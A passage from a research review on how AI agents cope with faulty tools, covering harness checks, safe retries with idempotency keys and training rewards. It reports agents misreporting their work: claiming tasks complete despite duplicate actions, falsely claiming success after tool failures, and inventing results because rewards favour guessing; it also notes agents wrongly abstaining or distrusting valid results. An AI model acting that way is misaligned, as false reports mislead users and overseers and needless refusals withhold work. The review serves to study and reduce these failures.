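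Since a system can avoid all errors by never answering, Dip and colleagues also compared risk and coverage. Risk is the share of answers that are wrong, and coverage is the share of tasks that get an answer. The table converts their figures for the original faults at a 25% fault rate into approximate numbers of answers per 1,000 tasks.

| Harness | Coverage | Risk | Right answers | Wrong answers |
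|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 90% | 24.6% | 680 | 220 |
| Judge with count check, as advice | 91% | 24.0% | 690 | 220 |
| SilentGuard | 67% | 3.3% | 640 | 20 |
| Automatic repair | 80% | 3.9% | 770 | 30 |

SilentGuard prevents about 200 wrong answers and loses about 40 right ones. Many services probably have a fault rate far below 25%, which would shrink both numbers. The guard's main drawback would then be the time it adds, because it didn't reduce accuracy on tasks with no fault.

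Withholding an answer is worthwhile only if a wrong answer would do enough harm. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −λ. With the original faults, SilentGuard is better than no guard if λ is above (16.4 − 2.4) / (74.0 − 1.7), or about 0.2, but better than automatic repair only if λ is above about 44. With the new faults, the threshold for beating repair falls to 0.8. Repair is therefore much more attractive when the operator knows which faults to expect.

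SilentGuard needed no extra model calls, but its queries made a faulty run take 18.9 seconds instead of 9.2. The agent also took more turns, so token use rose from 3,183 to 9,055. The judge took 47.2 seconds per run. Checking the conditions in random order and stopping at the first failure caught just as many faults with fewer queries. This doesn't reduce the number of queries for healthy results, which have to pass every test.

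### Helping the agent recover

An agent can sometimes recover if the harness identifies what to fix. Dip and colleagues gave the seven models documentation for nine real services with one filter name slightly wrong. SilentGuard reduced wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3% and raised correct answers from 3.5% to 69.5%. Nearly all the gain came from rejecting parameters that were not on the service's published list. That check alone reduced wrong answers to 21.0%. On some services the rejection message listed the right parameter, so the agent could switch to it.

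This check takes few resources, but it covers only parameter names. In another test, the documentation gave the wrong date format for a valid iNaturalist filter, and the service silently ignored the date. With the parameter check alone, every answer was wrong. The full system reduced the share of wrong answers to 20.0%, but only 2.9% of answers were correct.

Software can learn some checks from examples. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) describes a monitor that looks for patterns in clean runs and treats them as contracts. For example, if a price was positive in every clean run, a negative price breaks the contract. Other contracts require a reply to repeat the flight number from the request, or a status to be one of a known set. When a result breaks a contract, the monitor leaves the result in place and adds a warning, with a list of tools that could do the same step.

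On 80 ToolMaze tasks with silent faults, the monitor raised four models' combined completion rate from 10.9% to 28.1%. The list of tools seems to account for most of the gain. In a separate test, agents completed 43 of 114 tasks when every result carried a warning with the list, 30 when the warning left out the list, and 29 with no warning. Many agents may have had enough evidence of these fairly obvious faults but not known what to try next.

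Contracts catch far fewer faults when the wrong value looks normal. The monitor detected about 80% of ToolMaze's silent faults and raised false alarms on 1.4% of clean results. On faults modelled on real incidents, it detected about 46%. In one of the two models tested, the detection rate was 83% for faults that changed structured values and 22% for corruption inside plausible text. In Dip and colleagues' counting tasks, learned contracts flagged 3.5% of faulty runs and 6.2% of clean ones. Even when the harness withheld the flagged results, 70.9% of answers were wrong.

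False alarms can also mislead an agent. In Panthi and Abdelfattah's runs with no fault, agents completed 74 of 114 tasks with the monitor and 74 without it, but five tasks succeeded only with it and five only without it. When a result fails a learned check, SilentGuard therefore warns the agent instead of withholding the result, unless the check has held on at least 98 clean examples. The evidence for this caution is weak. On 80 ToolMaze tasks, the success rate was 33.5% with warnings and 32.1% when results were withheld.

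Developers can also write contracts by hand. In Liu and colleagues' ToolGate (unrelated to the tool-skipping classifier of the same name described earlier), each tool has a precondition and a postcondition. A booking tool might require a valid flight number before the call and a booking reference in the reply. The harness blocks a call that fails the precondition and discards a result that fails the postcondition.

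With GPT-5.2, the full system averaged 57.0% success on three groups of realistic tasks. Success fell to 52.5% without the preconditions and to 46.2% without the postconditions, so checking results seems more valuable than checking requests. But the system rejected 11.8% of calls because of their results, and more than half of these rejections were for empty results. An empty result can be correct, and the study doesn't report how many valid results the system discarded. The study also didn't inject silent faults.

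Format checks alone miss a valid request for the wrong thing. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* tested a monitor that stops an agent after its second format or tool error. The monitor stopped 3.2% of runs in which the researchers had inserted a valid but wrong argument, and 3.5% of runs of the same tasks without the inserted error.

### When is it safe to try again?

Retrying is often the best response when an agent is only reading data and the fault is brief. Dip and colleagues tested a harness that sent every call twice and kept the second result. On ToolMaze tasks with a one-time silent fault, it raised success from 39.9% to 60.4%, while SilentGuard reached 47.6%. With lasting faults, retrying raised success only from 25.6% to 27.0%, and in the test with real services it left 89.5% of answers wrong. Retrying every call also repeated an average of 2.36 actions, such as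 bookings, payments or messages, per ToolMaze run, compared with 0.24 for SilentGuard.

Retrying an action can do harm even after an explicit timeout. Suppose an agent sends a hotel booking at 12:00:00 and gets a timeout at 12:00:30. It checks the list of bookings, finds nothing, and books again at 12:00:40. The original request was still in a queue and goes through at 12:01:30, so the guest now has two rooms. The agent was notified of the timeout but not that the first request was still queued.

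In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models in simulated services for billing, email, support tickets and other tasks. When an action had succeeded but the reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated it in 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked before retrying. When the original request was still in progress, they duplicated the action in 56% of runs. When the network delivered one request twice, the rate was 74%, as no error appeared and the models had no reason to check.

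Checking cannot fully solve the problem of late requests. If a request is lost, the agent has to resend it at some point to finish the task. If the request is instead delayed past that point, every check until then gives the same result as if it were lost, so the agent resends it and the action happens twice.

Waiting works if the delay has a short, known limit. When every late request took 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking gave the right number of actions in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour gave the right number in only 84% of runs, and the average run took about 50 minutes.

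An idempotency key is a better solution where the service supports one. The key is a unique label on a request, and the service performs an action only once per label, however many copies arrive. When Li made every action accept keys, duplicates from late requests fell from 61% to 9% across four models, and duplicates from double delivery fell from 74% to 7%. None of the 432 retries of late requests that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates from late requests came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it when retrying.

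The harness can prevent those mistakes by attaching the key itself and keeping it the same. Some models easily pick the wrong key. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and showed it a second, invalid one. Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 trials when the prompt called the invalid one an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time.

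In their analysis, a retry is justified only if a valid key protects it or there is proof that the first attempt ended without any effect and can't take effect later. An empty search result is not proof. Ordinary client software often retries automatically after a timeout, whether or not either condition holds. In Li's tests, such retries reduced the share of runs that completed every action exactly once from 72% to 50%. Agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that had a duplicate action, so the duplicate can stay hidden from the user.

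If a service doesn't accept idempotency keys, checking before a retry still prevents many duplicates. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, tested this with timeouts, delayed updates, conflicting changes and partly completed operations. Their wrapper attaches a key where possible, and retries an action only after checking that it hasn't had its full intended effect. It has to check an invoice's number and amount, for example, because a partly completed operation can create the record but leave fields empty.

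At the highest fault level, the wrapper reduced duplicates from 72% to 20% in a task that activated a customer account, and from 76% to 20% in a task that recorded an invoice. Success on the customer task rose from 64% to 100%. These figures probably overstate the benefit over a typical agent, because the comparison agent was instructed to retry without checking and leave out keys. Both tasks used one small model in a simulator, with 25 runs per condition.

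A separate test by Mansoor and colleagues suggests that most of the benefit came from checking. A version that checked but never retried succeeded in about 80% of runs and caused duplicates in 20%, compared with about 72% and 28% for the full wrapper. The difference is small for a test of this size, but it doesn't support retrying by default.

Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone, so it's safest to check them before they happen. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) holds irreversible actions back until a group of related steps is ready to become final. If the group fails, the system cancels the held actions and tries to reverse the others. This delay would give another check time to catch a false account balance before the agent places an order, but it wouldn't reveal the error by itself.

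### Which check suits which fault?

When a check fails, the harness should withhold the result if the failure is strong evidence of a fault, or pass the result on with a warning if the check is often wrong. The table shows how this rule applies to the main kinds of fault.

| Fault | Suitable check | Response | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error or timeout while reading | The error itself | Retry, then report the failure | A plausible wrong value on the retry |
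| Timeout during an action | Idempotency key, or a check of the full effect | Retry with the same key, or only if the first attempt can no longer take effect | Late requests, if there is no key |
| Double delivery of a request | Idempotency key on the first attempt | Send the key every time | Services that don't accept keys |
| Visibly unusable or impossible value | Format rules and contracts | Warn and list other tools | Normal-looking values |
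| Wrong parameter name | Published parameter list | Reject the call and list valid names | Wrong values and filters inside a text query |
| Ignored filter or capped total | Count check or changed filter value | Withhold the count | Errors that keep the counts consistent |
| Missing rows or a consistently false value | Independent source | Withhold the value or report the conflict | Errors that both sources share |

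The last fault is the hardest for a harness to handle, because every query to the same service can return the same false answer. Kaynar and colleagues' monitor had this problem when it recalculated a total from half a table. For a high-stakes decision, the harness needs a separate record, such as a bank statement to check against an account tool's output. If no such record exists, the harness can still require a person to confirm any irreversible action before the agent takes it.

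## Which training signals teach language-model agents to handle degraded tools?

Training can change how a model responds to failed tools, while checks in the harness only work around its behaviour. The effect of training depends on what it rewards, and many common rewards favour a confident answer over an admission that a tool has failed.

### The incentive to guess

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs k points. If the agent has a chance p of being right, answering earns p − k(1 − p) on average. That is better than abstaining only when

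p > k / (1 + k)

With k = 0, guessing increases the agent's expected reward whenever it has any chance of being right, even if the tool returned nothing, but with k = 3, guessing does so only if the agent is more than 75% likely to be right.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models guess partly because developers aim for high scores on benchmarks, most of which give no credit for "I don't know" and take nothing off for a wrong answer. They propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in the test instructions. Results from AbstentionBench (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) are consistent with this account. The benchmark covers 20 datasets, with questions that are unanswerable, underspecified or based on false premises, and training for reasoning worsened abstention by 24% on average. Such training usually rewards correct answers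 to questions that have one, so a model gets little practice in declining. These tests don't involve broken tools, so they are only indirect evidence about agents.

A penalty also can't make an agent recognise a plausible wrong value. If a tool is right 98% of the time and its errors look normal, then p, the chance that a reply is right, is 98% for every reply. The agent should then answer every time if the penalty k is below 49 and abstain every time if it is above 49. No value of k would make the agent reject only the wrong 2%, and to do that it has to learn to look for more evidence.

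### What agents learn when tools always work

A reward for the correct final answer encourages an agent to check tool results only if tools sometimes fail during training. Suppose a fraction π of results are wrong, a check catches a fraction d of those, and the agent then finds the right answer. If each check reduces the reward by c, checking raises the expected reward only when πd > c. If tools never fail, π is zero and checking only lowers the reward.

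Even a small penalty for extra steps can affect whether an agent benefits from checking its tools' results. In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) give a reward of 1 for a customer-service task completed in up to 12 steps and deduct 0.02 for each further step. A check that adds one step beyond the twelfth and catches 90% of faults raises the expected reward only if more than 2.2% of results are wrong.

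The training algorithm can magnify that cost. Several of these studies use a version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which runs a group of attempts at the same task and scores each one as

(reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose eight attempts all succeed with a healthy tool, but one uses a thirteenth step for a check. That attempt receives a reward of 0.98 and the others receive 1. After subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation, the attempt with the check scores −2.6 and the others score +0.4, so training makes checking less likely.

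In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on how training with working tools affects recovery from tool errors. They replaced the reply to an agent's first call with one of six error messages, such as a timeout, and scored the agent's next call. The table compares versions of one small model, Qwen2.5-3B.

| Training | Correct with no fault | Correct after an error |
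|---|---|---|
| No tool-use training | 60.8% | 37.1% |
| Imitating correct calls | 59.8% | 2.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with unaltered data | 63.8% | 32.3% |
| Reinforcement learning with altered requests and tool descriptions | 64.3% | 41.2% |

Training the model to imitate correct calls almost eliminated its recovery from failed calls but barely changed its ordinary accuracy. The demonstrations probably taught it what a good first call looks like but not what to do when a call fails. Reinforcement learning on unaltered data harmed recovery much less, and the difference between the resulting model and the original may be due to chance.

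Training with working tools doesn't always teach models to trust them blindly, however. The mathematics models in Xu and colleagues' study had all been trained by reinforcement learning, yet they often ignored correct code results. Their Python interpreter presumably worked during training, but the code they wrote was sometimes wrong, so overruling its output would sometimes have led to the right answer and earned a reward.

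### Imitating recoveries

Training can also include demonstrations of recovery. Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025), in *PALADIN*, built about 50,000 training runs from ToolBench, a large collection of tool-use tasks, as follows:

1. They cut a run off at its first tool failure.
2. They gave GPT-5 the task, the error and a dictionary of more than 50 faults with advice for each. GPT-5 then wrote the rest of the run, which might retry the call, switch tools, or stop and explain why.
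3. They labelled the corrective steps "Recovery:" and trained models to imitate the runs, with extra weight on those steps.
4. They made about 20% of the runs fault-free, so that the models would keep their ordinary skills.

At run time, the agent also looks up the most similar of about 55 stored failures and follows its advice. With both parts, Gemma-3-12B recovered from 89.68% of failures (89.86% in the abstract), compared with 23.75% for the original model. Without the lookup, it recovered from 61.4%, so the lookup accounts for about 28 of the 66 points gained. The full system also reduced false claims of success from 71% of failures to 17%.

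Most of the faults the paper lists are signalled, such as server errors, timeouts, rate limits and rejected credentials. Others produce visibly unusable output, such as broken formatting or a word where a number should be. The list does not include plausible wrong values. If a tool returned a normal-looking but false bank balance, the lookup would have nothing to match, so the 89.68% is not evidence that the method works for such faults.

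The evidence on unfamiliar errors is also weak. Vuddanti and colleagues report recovery rates of 79.8–96.1% for four models on errors missing from the dictionary, but all four figures match the main results to one decimal place, so it is unclear whether they come from a separate test. GPT-5 also wrote the demonstrations, simulated the tools and graded the results, which may favour models trained to recover in its style.

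Imitation mainly teaches models the responses in the demonstrations. When Vuddanti and colleagues trained models on failures without the recoveries GPT-5 had written, the models tended to retry once and often missed chances to switch tools.

Yang and colleagues' preference training reduced adoption only slightly. It used only pairs of responses to corrupted search results, so a model could satisfy every pair by rejecting all search results. To teach a model to distinguish correct results from corrupted ones, the training set would also need pairs in which the better response accepts a correct result.

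### Breaking tools during reinforcement learning

Some methods that train agents to recover from errors don't involve faulty tools. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) turns a model's own bad calls into new training tasks. A simulator that is given the correct call writes an error message without revealing it, and the model makes several attempts to continue from there. The reward depends on the format, the choice of tool, its arguments and the length of the response.

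Compared with ordinary GRPO, this raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the Berkeley benchmark from 42.75% to 46.75% and its recovery rate after an error by 5.7 points. With one generic error message for every mistake, accuracy was 44.00%, so most of the gain came from specific messages. But in all of these cases, the error was caused by a faulty call. A model that learns to revise its call after every error might keep rewriting a valid call to a broken service. *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025) also trains on faulty calls, and lists noisy tool outputs and partial outages among the problems its training may not cover.

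Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, train agents with damaged tool replies. Some replies become errors, and others are cut short, misleading or padded with irrelevant detail. The simulated users can also be vague or change their minds. The reward depends only on completing the task. Training begins without faults, and the faults become more frequent and harder once they reduce success by less than five percentage points. At most half of the attempts at a task contain faults.

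The table shows the success of Qwen3-8B on food-delivery tasks after different kinds of training. "Faults" here includes the difficult users.

| Training | Tested with faults | Tested without faults |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.75% | 13.75% |
| No faults | 16.00% | 21.25% |
| Faults in every attempt | 13.25% | 14.75% |
| Faults in some attempts, fixed difficulty | 20.00% | 21.50% |
| Faults in some attempts, rising difficulty | 21.50% | 22.25% |

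Putting faults in every attempt removed most of the benefit of training, even on tasks without faults. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) found a similar limit with a 3-billion-parameter model, which tolerated occasional "tool not available" errors during training but did clearly worse when 10% of calls failed. This is probably because an agent that rarely succeeds gets too few rewards to learn from.

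Chen, Cai and colleagues don't report results for misleading replies separately from other faults, so their model may have improved only on the easier faults. On retail tasks with faults, it made 11.4 tool calls per task, compared with 13.7 after ordinary reinforcement learning, so the gain probably didn't come from extra calls to check results.

*Bench2Robust* reports separate results for silent faults. It injects six kinds of explicit error and three silent faults: partial, stale and false data. By default, each call has a 40% chance of a fault, with up to five faults per task. During training, the prompt contains a "tool memory", which lists alternative tools, past recovery rates, and advice on when to retry, verify or stop.

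Chen, Nguyen and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on held-out retail tasks with faults. When they removed the memory for the test, reinforcement learning raised the model's success from 20.1% to 26.4%. The untrained model with the memory did better, at 36.9%, and the trained model with the memory reached 40.8%. The next table shows the results by fault.

| Fault | Untrained | Untrained, with memory | Trained, with memory |
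|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 12.4% | 32.5% | 38.1% |
| Partial data | 20.6% | 29.1% | 33.6% |
| Stale data | 28.9% | 31.6% | 37.0% |
| False data | 33.8% | 29.2% | 39.8% |

The memory helped greatly with timeouts but seemed to hurt slightly with false data, where there was no error message to trigger its advice. Training added 10.6 points for false data, which is some evidence that an agent can learn to cope with plausible wrong values. But a task could contain several kinds of fault, so the agent may have improved by handling the others better. The faults were also temporary, with at most two in a row from the same tool, so repeating a call could often fix them. An agent trained this way might learn to repeat calls, which wouldn't help with a lasting fault.

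Zhou and colleagues provide the clearest test on unfamiliar faults. They trained a model on misspelled requests, duplicate tools and misleading descriptions, but never on errors that occur while a tool is running. Its accuracy after such an error was 41.2%, compared with 32.3% for the model trained on unaltered data.

Most of that improvement seems to come from persistence. The share of failures in which the model made no further call fell from 47.0% to 34.2%. But a model gets full credit on the test for trying the correct tool again after any of the six errors, including a rejected login. In the PALADIN dictionary, the recommended response to invalid credentials or missing permission is to stop, so the same retry can count as a recovery in one study and a mistake in the other. Persistence also doesn't help when a tool returns a plausible but wrong value.

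### Rewarding an honest failure

Most of these rewards give an agent no reason to admit failure. In some *Bench2Robust* training tasks, every useful tool is blocked and the right response is to stop and pass the problem on. An agent can earn up to 0.3 for correct steps in an unfinished task, and it earns the same whether it reports the failure or invents a result. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues left out a reward for stopping because it might encourage agents to give up too early.

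OpenAI's reward for admitting failure, described earlier, greatly reduced deceptive responses in tests with faults like those in training. But those tests don't show how often GPT-5 wrongly reported failure when its tools worked.

The worry about giving up too early is reasonable, because faults are usually much more common in training than in use. Suppose a database returns an empty result in 10% of healthy calls, when nothing matches, and in 50% of faulty ones. If half of all training calls are faulty, the answer "No records exist" is right for only 17% of empty results, so with k = 3 the agent should learn to abstain. If only 2% of calls are faulty in real use, that answer is right 91% of the time, but the trained agent may still abstain. The vision-language models trained to decline questions about missing or wrong images also sometimes declined when the image was valid.

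Because researchers know which faults they injected, they can reduce this problem by rewarding a failure report only when a fault blocked the task and penalising one when the tools worked. They also need enough healthy calls in training, since an empty result is ambiguous and the best response depends on how common faults are. Training with frequent faults doesn't necessarily ruin performance when faults are rare. When Chen, Nguyen and colleagues reduced the fault rate from 40% of calls to 5%, their trained model with the memory still succeeded in 62.2% of tasks, compared with 53.2% for the untrained model without the memory.

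Another option is to reward calibrated confidence, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The agent states a confidence c with its answer and loses (c − y)², where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its average loss is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

which is smallest when c = p. If p is 0.8, stating 0.8 costs 0.16 on average, while claiming certainty costs 0.20. Developers then don't have to choose one value of k for every use. A user can accept 80% confidence for a restaurant suggestion and demand 99% for a payment.

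An agent trained to state its confidence learns confidence levels that fit the tools it trained with. If a tool's answers were right 99% of the time in training, the agent may still state 99% confidence after the tool starts returning false values in a fifth of calls. None of the five studies compared below includes stated confidence in its training signal.

### What a sound test needs

A sound test includes types of fault absent from training. For example, a model trained on altered numbers might learn to spot odd decimal places, which would not help when a service ignores a filter and returns an accurate count of the wrong records.

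The test also has to measure accuracy and false alarms when the tools are working properly. An agent can reject a good result, waste several calls and still answer correctly, so accuracy alone can miss false alarms. *When Tools Lie* (2026), a test of mathematical agents with corrupted tools, counts how often agents flag valid outputs as wrong on 31 problems where the tools had no fault. This count includes runs whose final answers couldn't be graded, since the transcript still shows whether the agent distrusted the tool.

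None of the five training studies in the table reports a comparable false-alarm rate.

| Study | Faults absent from training | Result with no fault | Plausible wrong values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vuddanti and colleagues | Reported, but the rates match the main results | No separate figure | None listed |
| Zhang and colleagues | New tools, but no faulty ones | First-attempt success up by 1.75 points | None |
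| Chen, Cai and colleagues | No separate result | 22.25%, against 21.25% after training without faults | Included, but no separate result |
| Chen, Nguyen and colleagues | None | 64.5%, against 64.3% before training | 39.8%, against 29.2% before training, both with the memory |
| Zhou and colleagues | Six kinds of error message | 64.3%, against 63.8% after training on unaltered data | None |
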